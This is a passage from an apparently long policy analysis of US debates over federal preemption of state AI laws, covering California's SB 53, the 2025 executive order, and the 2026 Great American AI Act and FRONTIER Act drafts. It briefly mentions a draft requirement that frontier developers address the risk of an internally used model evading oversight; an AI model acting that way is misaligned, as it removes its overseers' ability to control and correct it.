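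It matters much less for SB 53, which mainly requires companies to publish documents. Perault and Ramaswamy are right that a company could not limit a safety disclosure to one state, but it has no need to, because the same document can serve the whole country.

### When one state's rules spread

Advocates of state regulation often quote Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a state may serve as a laboratory and try experiments "without risk to the rest of the country." Chilson replies that state AI rules do affect the rest of the country. "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment," he told Reason. He cited the California privacy agency's rules on automated decisions, which he said would force companies to reengineer their products nationwide.

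Reason's 2024 article *AI Could Become the Next Victim of the 'Sacramento Effect'* named this spillover. It cites Thierer, but he calls it "the dreaded so-called California effect," as in R Street Institute's *Billions in AI investments are caught in regulatory crosshairs*. He and Frazier developed the argument in August 2025 in R Street Institute's *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy* and criticized SB 53, then still a bill, for not making clear which developers it covered.

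The spillover argument fits poorly with the patchwork argument. If every company follows California's rules, the cost of complying with fifty different sets disappears. The remaining objection is that the wrong legislature wrote the rules, or that they are too strict. Thierer made both the patchwork and spillover arguments in his testimony, warning of dozens of conflicting definitions and of lawmakers in Sacramento and Albany dictating policy to everyone.

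Each argument can be true of different laws, but the same law can't fully support both. If state laws differ only in strictness, a company can satisfy them all by meeting the strictest standard. It can't do that if states require different forms or define terms differently. Frazier and Thierer describe the frontier laws of California and New York as similar, which makes those laws poor examples of a patchwork.

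How far a rule spreads also depends on what it regulates. In *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence*, Josephson (2024) examined what makes companies follow California's rules elsewhere. The state must have a large market and the capacity and will to regulate strictly, and companies must be unable to leave or to sell a separate version there. He put the chance of such an effect at about 80 percent for privacy rules on training data and about 20 percent for rules based on the computing power used in training. These are one author's rough estimates, made before SB 53 existed.

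Frazier objected to spillover partly on democratic grounds. He told the hearing that people in other states would be using AI shaped by legislators they cannot vote out. A federal law would solve that problem even if it copied California's rules word for word, so the objection supports deciding the rules nationally but has no bearing on how light they should be.

Thierer's testimony also quotes a 1997 article by the law professor Dan Burk, who worried that no state can try lighter regulation of online services if those services all follow the strictest state's rules. This concern builds on the idea of states as laboratories for policy, since an experiment teaches little without a comparison.

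Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, opposed preemption at the same hearing. In *Written Testimony of Professor Neil Richards* (2025), he credits the states with requiring websites to post privacy policies and companies to tell customers about data breaches. States also stopped employers from demanding workers' social media passwords. He says none of these rules would exist if Congress had banned state internet laws in 2000. He thinks it would be reckless to stop states from regulating AI now, when people can be sure that AI will cause harms but can't be sure which ones.

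Richards describes California's privacy law as a national model. This is roughly the influence that Chilson complains about, so they disagree largely over whether California's rules are good. Richards is less convincing when he says that without state privacy and security laws, people would still be afraid to enter credit card details online. He gives no evidence, and federal law had capped cardholders' losses from fraud since the 1970s. His list of state laws is better evidence, because Congress did nothing for decades about most of the problems they address.

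### Thierer's narrower proposal

In the September testimony, Thierer told Congress that it could try the moratorium again or preempt specific kinds of state law. He made three recommendations for the second option.

First, he argued that Congress should preempt state regulation of frontier models and the companies that build them, because state officials lack the technical expertise and classified national security information that federal officials have. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would oversee the safety of these models. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards.

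Second, Congress should stop states from requiring audits or impact assessments to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Any such requirements should come from the federal government. Third, NIST and CAISI should run a permanent working group to agree with the states on common definitions and standards in areas that Congress has not preempted, such as child safety.

States would keep their generally applicable laws and their authority over policy on AI in policing, schools and elections. They could also run "sandboxes," in which regulators relax some rules so companies can try new products under supervision.

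In 2024, Thierer had wanted to rule out a new general-purpose AI regulator, so a federal body overseeing frontier models was a concession. But he did not say what developers would have to do, and he mentioned transparency requirements only as something Congress might consider, so his plan would have ended SB 53's duties without guaranteeing any federal ones. Frazier, testifying beside him, also wanted to leave regulation of AI development to Congress, yet he called SB 53 the "least bad option" he had seen and said he very much agreed with its whistleblower protections. Lofgren doubted NIST could do the job after the administration's cuts to the agency.

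As a general guide, Thierer suggested that Congress set the rules for developing AI and the states police its use. Richards came close to agreeing when he told the hearing that states have a particularly strong role where businesses deploy AI, as in hiring and consumer protection.

However, Thierer's second recommendation does not follow this distinction. Colorado's impact assessments govern how employers use AI, and he objects to them because they come before anyone has been harmed. Someone could accept his distinction and still think Colorado should regulate its own employers in advance.

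A rule that appears to govern how AI is used can also affect how it is developed. The International Center for Law & Economics, a free-market research group, surveyed state AI bills in *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble?*, published on Truth on the Market. *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble?* gives the example of a fraud law that makes model developers jointly liable for what fraudsters do. Developers would have to redesign their models to protect themselves.

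Roughly three-quarters of the bills in the survey concern uses of AI, and the rest concern how companies design or develop models. A federal law that covered only models would therefore leave most state activity alone, which should reassure people who fear that preemption would wipe out state AI law. Such a law would also do little about most of the thousand bills Thierer warned of.

Counts of enacted laws suggest the same thing. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a tally of 107 AI laws passed by 41 states in 2024. Twenty-two states banned AI-generated sexual images of children or of people who had not consented, and 17 restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure. For 2025, MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025) found only 26 new laws with broad requirements for private companies. Rice's *The State of State AI* (2025) also reports that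 legislators moved from sweeping frameworks toward narrower laws centered on transparency. These counts don't measure burden, because one strict law on training could cost developers more than twenty on deepfakes.

### Preemption in exchange for federal duties

Ball left Mercatus to work in the Trump administration. In the fall of 2025, after leaving government, he published a draft bill in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. Unlike Thierer, he spelled out what companies would owe the public in return for preemption.

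Developers that spend heavily on AI research would have to disclose how they test for and reduce the most serious risks. Ball thinks a modest rule is justified because there is enough evidence that frontier models can help people carry out cyberattacks or misuse biology. Developers with very many users would have to publish a "model specification," which describes how they intend a model to behave, with an annex on how they treat children.

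The separate thresholds apply to different companies. Character.AI, which makes popular companion chatbots, would probably have to publish a specification but not a safety disclosure. Safe Superintelligence spends large sums on research and has no public product, so it would have to publish only the safety disclosure.

In exchange, for three years states could not enact laws aimed at AI developers on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health. They could still regulate how therapists or schools use AI, and generally applicable laws, including judge-made negligence law, would stay in force. The federal duties would be permanent and would remain after the ban expired. SB 53's central requirement, which Ball says he built on, would thus survive as federal law.

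In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) argues that in bargains like this, Congress should preempt only as much as it regulates. If it adopted transparency rules and whistleblower protections for frontier developers, for example, it could fairly override the matching sections of SB 53, but not state laws on self-driving cars. He makes an exception for cases where Congress has specifically decided that nobody should regulate a narrow, well-understood area.

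By this test, only part of Ball's bill is a straight exchange. It would replace state disclosure rules with federal ones, but it would block state rules on pricing, discrimination and mental health without replacing them. Bullock still thinks Ball strikes roughly the right balance, because the categories are fairly specific and the ban is short. He would narrow the mental health category and suggests cutting the ban from three years to two, noting that ChatGPT had not yet been released three years earlier. Thierer's frontier proposal would meet the test only if Congress gave CAISI rules to apply.

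The historical record partly supports both sides. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that preventing a patchwork has been Congress's most frequent reason for preempting state laws on new technology. But differences between state laws have not typically been enough. The industry also had to be a truly national market, in which the savings from operating at scale outweighed the benefits of local choice. They think the development of large models meets this condition but many uses of AI do not. Writing shortly before SB 53 became law, they judged conflicting state rules on development to be a plausible but unrealized threat.

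Congress has also acted against a single state's law. In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Experts broadly agreed that such food posed no extra risk, and about half the states had similar proposals pending. Less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed a bill that replaced it with a much weaker federal standard. Fu and Phillips-Robins draw three conditions for such preemption from this case: the state must be an outlier, its rule must be a bad one, and the rule must have a real prospect of becoming the national standard. SB 53 might meet the third, but it is hard to call an outlier because New York passed a similar law within months.

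The Vermont case also suggests that Congress can wait until a state passes a bad law before acting. Bullock prefers to wait, because nobody could have sensibly divided the regulation of electricity between Washington and the states a few years after its invention. But he concedes that early rules can become entrenched, and that polarization may make it harder for Congress to correct state laws one at a time than it was in the twentieth century.

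## From executive order to draft federal law (December 2025 to December 2026)

In March 2025, nine months before President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, Chilson proposed one to the White House. He and Josh Smith, who leads the Abundance Institute's work on energy policy, were responding to the administration's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan. In *Comment on Request for Information*, Chilson and Smith (2025) asked for an "anti-patchwork" order that would make a single, light-touch regime federal policy. They also wanted the government to use its money and lawyers against restrictive state laws, and to ask Congress for legislation.

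### The plan and the order

Trump's order of December 11, 2025 overlaps with much of the plan but leaves some of it out.

| Subject | March 2025 plan | December 2025 order |
|---|---|---|
| Federal policy | One regime, "light touch, permissionless, and innovator-led" | A "minimally burdensome" national framework |
| Federal money | Agencies say when a state's AI rules would cost it federal funds, including chip and broadband money | The Commerce Department withholds some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws; agencies consider conditions on other grants |
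| Lawsuits | The Attorney General prepares to support a private dormant Commerce Clause case | A Justice Department task force sues states itself, on that and other grounds |
| Federal Trade Commission | Comments on how state bills would affect competition | Explains when federal law on deception overrides state rules that make AI alter truthful answers |
| Federal contractors | Exempt from state AI rules that hinder their work | Nothing |
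| Permits | Priority for projects in AI-friendly states | Nothing |
| Legislation | Limits on developers' liability, a safe harbor or a "right to compute" | Aides draft a preemption bill that spares state laws on child safety, data centers and state purchasing |

Trump also told the Commerce Department to list onerous state laws and the FCC to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones. The plan includes neither idea.

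The order and the plan are most alike on funding and lawsuits, but that doesn't show that the plan influenced the order. Both ideas had other advocates. The Senate had tied its moratorium to the same broadband program in June 2025, and Perault and Ramaswamy had made the dormant Commerce Clause argument for a16z. The order doesn't credit the plan, but that is weak evidence against influence, because Chilson and Smith included a notice that the government could reuse their text without attribution.

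There is better evidence of a link between Mercatus and the White House. After leaving Mercatus, Ball helped draft the AI Action Plan, which recommended keeping federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules. But he had left the government before Trump signed the order.

The order has serious legal limits. A president can't preempt state law just by announcing a policy. Federal agencies can sometimes preempt it, but only with power from Congress, and Congress has never given the FCC general authority over AI. The task force's Commerce Clause claims would have to pass the same difficult tests as a private company's.

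The funding conditions have a similar problem, since Congress decides the terms of federal grants and set up the broadband program in 2021 to extend internet access. In *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks*, Satya Marar of Mercatus (2026) defends conditions on this money on the ground that states remain free to spend their own. But Marar was writing about conditions that would remove barriers to building infrastructure, which have an obvious connection to broadband that a state's rules on AI in hiring lack.

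The order could still discourage a state from legislating, because a lawsuit or a delayed grant is costly even if the state eventually wins. But it could not give companies a reliable national rule. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group that is generally skeptical of regulation, concluded in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) that preemption would need a bipartisan deal even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

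### What the White House asked of Congress

Chilson and Thierer appealed to Congress again in January 2026, as two of the 43 signatories of Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026). The signatories included free-market groups and technology trade associations, but nobody from Mercatus. They asked Congress to preempt "certain" state AI laws temporarily while it worked on a lasting framework. They did not name the laws or say how long the preemption should last.

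This was close to the moratorium the Senate had rejected 99 to 1, and it had the same weakness, since no federal rules would immediately replace the state ones.

In late March the White House published a four-page framework for legislation. Only one of its seven sections is about preemption. The others cover matters such as child safety, AI-enabled fraud, electricity bills, intellectual property and training for workers. Chilson (2026), in *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy*, compared the framework to the term sheet that parties exchange early in a business deal. States would keep their generally applicable laws, their control over zoning for data centers, and their rules on their own use of AI. Marar adds that they could still prosecute crimes committed with AI.

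Marar welcomed the framework but wanted Congress to preempt state privacy laws too. More than 20 states have comprehensive privacy laws. He quotes Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, who says that because these laws use different models, a business may not be able to satisfy them all by following the strictest. That is a good answer to the objection that one strict state's rules would in practice become the national standard.

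His figures don't support it, however. He cites a study that found 33 percent fewer new apps in Europe than expected after the EU's privacy regulation, and an estimate that California's privacy act cost businesses $55 billion. Each figure concerns a single law, so it is evidence about strict rules rather than rules that differ from place to place. He also says that the main federal privacy bill of the Biden years did not preempt state laws, but it would have preempted most of them, with a list of exceptions, and California's Democrats objected to it for that reason.

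Thierer wanted more than uniformity. In March, Senator Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium, released her own draft of a national AI law. Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* quotes Thierer in an attack on the draft.

### Consistency or immunity

Some critics said the framework would give AI companies immunity and compared it to Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online platforms from most liability for what their users post. Chilson rejected the comparison. He argued that Section 230 limited liability under existing legal theories because lawsuits threatened to kill the early internet, whereas the framework would stop state legislatures from creating new duties and new grounds for suing developers over harms that other people cause. He said "the point of preemption isn't immunity, it is consistency," since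 general tort law would still apply.

This description of the framework is mostly fair. A developer that is already liable for negligence under a state's general law would remain liable. But nobody yet knows how far negligence law makes a developer responsible when a stranger misuses its model. If courts decide that the developer isn't responsible, a state legislature could normally change that result. The framework would take away that power, so preemption would work much like immunity in those cases.

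Chilson had also asked for more than the framework offers. In the 2025 plan, he and Smith suggested a "negative liability law" to limit developers' liability for damage that third parties do with their general-purpose models. This is very close to Section 230, with model users in place of people who post online. Their safe harbor would have exempted developers who followed certain light-touch practices from other state and federal regulatory requirements.

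They argued that a developer can't predict every use of a general-purpose model, and that a developer that fears lawsuits will restrict what the model can do or which subjects it will discuss. They also argued that large companies can afford litigation better than small or open-source ones. They wanted the law to hold liable whoever deploys a model harmfully, and gave New York's deepfake law as an example. This approach works less well when the person at fault is anonymous or can't pay, or when the developer could have prevented the harm cheaply.

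Consistency is also an odd reason to preserve tort law, which differs from state to state. A developer subject to general negligence law still faces fifty versions of it. Chilson accepts that variation but objects to variation from new laws aimed at AI, so his position depends on a judgment that the new laws are worse.

### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption, and Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to work on the bill.

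For three years, the draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use or deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office said it would override California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, along with part of a California law on watermarking AI content. It would also "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, replacing them with federal duties.

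The watermarking law shows how hard it can be to separate development from use. The law seems to regulate use, because a watermark lets the public identify where an image came from, but the developer may have to build the watermark into the system.

The federal duties would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers would have to publish a framework explaining how they judge and manage catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in property damage. The framework would also have to cover the security of unreleased models and the risk that a model the company uses internally might evade oversight. Roll Call reports a maximum penalty of $1 million per day, while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation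 bill* (2026) reports $1 million per violation.

Private auditors licensed by CAISI would carry out compulsory checks on the developers. Ball proposed a similar but voluntary form of private governance at Mercatus in 2025. State attorneys general could enforce the federal duties, but the federal government could halt a state's case by filing its own, according to the Washington Examiner.

Chilson and Thierer (2026) came closest to addressing this bargain in *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, which was published ten days after the draft appeared but does not mention it. The federal government had just used its export control powers to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had disabled both models for all customers. Chilson and Thierer called this intervention worse than a licensing agency because officials had acted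 on concerns they did not explain. They asked Congress for "a balanced statutory framework for frontier model safety," with clear standards and civilians in charge.

So they accept that federal law should address frontier safety, which goes beyond the pause Thierer proposed in 2024. They still oppose licensing models before release. But they don't say which duties they would accept, or whether they would agree to compulsory audits in exchange for preemption. In 2022 they had preferred voluntary audits. At least one ally objected to the audits. NetChoice, a trade group that had signed the January letter with them, told the Washington Examiner that the "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets at risk.

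Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, describes a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and the reporting of catastrophic risk. Preemption limited to those subjects would come close to Bullock's rule that Congress should override state law only on subjects it regulates. Like Ball's draft bill, the FRONTIER Act bases coverage on how much a company spends on AI research. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in a House committee.

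### The case for differing state laws

Most opponents of the June draft wanted federal rules that set a floor states could build on. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft turned the existing floor of state law into a federal ceiling. In a letter that Check My Ads published, a coalition including the American Federation of Teachers asked the Senate majority leader for a strong floor and no ceiling. Some conservatives also objected, including Representative Chip Roy of Texas, who called preemption a "non-starter."

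A federal floor would protect people in states that never legislate, but it wouldn't give companies the single rulebook that preemption's supporters want, because states could still add to it no matter how high it was. A compromise is more likely to set a ceiling for some subjects and a floor for others.

Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search engine DuckDuckGo, goes further and defends the patchwork itself. In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, he argues that AI is too large and fast-moving for one legislature, even a competent one. He says several legislatures working in parallel will address more problems than one taking them in order, and will come up with independent ideas. He would have Congress set a floor for dangers such as threats to national security and let states go beyond it.

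This argument is persuasive for rules on how schools or employers use AI, because states can try different rules and compare the results. It is less persuasive for rules on how developers train models, because when a company trains one model for the whole country, the states have no differing results to compare.

Weinberg also thinks the costs are small. Laws like SB 53 apply to a few extremely rich companies, and he calls their compliance costs "a rounding error." He says the laws that apply to smaller companies mostly require notices and transparency. He is right about SB 53, but Colorado's law as enacted in 2024 required much more than notices.

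He has good reason to doubt that Congress would quickly replace the state rules it blocked, since it has never passed a general privacy law. But he also argues that the draft's other protections must be weak because all it does about AI's effect on jobs is fund a study. That doesn't follow, since the draft includes audits and large fines for frontier developers.

### After the November elections

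Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the old Congress ends in early January, it will expire and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

In the R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), Thierer predicts that Democrats in the new Congress will prefer investigations to a comprehensive AI law. He expects states to keep adding rules on chatbots, deepfakes and algorithmic pricing, and local moratoriums on data centers to get harsher. He thinks the burden will fall heavily on smaller companies that build applications, and he worries about open-source AI.

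Many of these rules would still stand under the 2026 federal proposals. The June draft would let states keep regulating how people use AI, which covers most laws on deepfakes and pricing, and the White House framework would let them keep control over zoning for data centers. Thierer now objects largely to laws that might remain in force even if a preemption bill passed.

Others are more hopeful. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, writes for the libertarian Cato Institute that members want heavy regulation but need a bill that Trump won't veto, so the result could be a light one. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, written with Lisa Klaassen and Kate Klonick, also sees a chance of a federal standard, but not of an end to the patchwork. Thierer's forecast seems safer for 2027, because Democrats can refuse a ceiling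 and Trump can veto a floor, which would leave the states to go on legislating. Still, a deal on frontier models alone is possible, since three of the six sponsors of the FRONTIER Act are Democrats.

Support for national AI rules no longer comes mainly from people who want light regulation. In *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue that Congress rather than the states must act decisively to control AI, because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. Someone can accept Thierer's claim that AI is a national matter and still conclude that it needs strict national control.

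### Predictions and results

In May 2025 Frazier and Thierer warned that the patchwork could undermine American AI innovation if it became established. That month Thierer told the House that European and state rules together risked constraining American developers. Chilson and Smith had written that China was poised to take the lead if the United States stumbled or slowed.

The industry kept growing while the states legislated. In April 2026 Chilson reported nearly $3 trillion in AI and related investment and "continued American dominance in AI model development," and credited Trump's policies. Anthropic, a California company, released Fable 5 in June, more than five months after SB 53 took effect. Customers lost access to it days later because of a federal order. Branch, a lawyer at the consumer group Public Citizen, asks why company valuations would be at record levels and so many data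 centers would be under construction if regulation were crushing innovation.

That is a fair reply to anyone who said state laws would quickly stop the industry, but the writers mostly predicted what would happen if strict state laws took effect, and that has not really happened. Although Congress did not preempt the states, the laws the writers feared most were slow to arrive. In August 2025, Colorado's legislature postponed its law's effective date from February to June 30, 2026. SB 53 added little to what most large developers were already doing.

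Total investment is also a poor measure of the harm the writers predicted, because a few very large companies account for much of the spending and the writers worried most about small ones. Hundreds of startups could fail or never start without visibly changing a total of $3 trillion. Chilson does not say what period his figure covers, or how much of the money companies had spent rather than only promised.

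No one knows how much companies would have invested without the state laws, either. Enthusiasm for AI could easily have outweighed a real cost from regulation. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the midterms, according to Smith, but investors were reacting both to a new Congress and to what the states might do next, and the size of the fall doesn't show how much each contributed. A better test would follow small AI companies before and after a demanding state law took effect, and compare them with similar companies that the law did not cover. Even that would be difficult if, as Thierer and Chilson argue, companies everywhere change their products to suit the strictest state.
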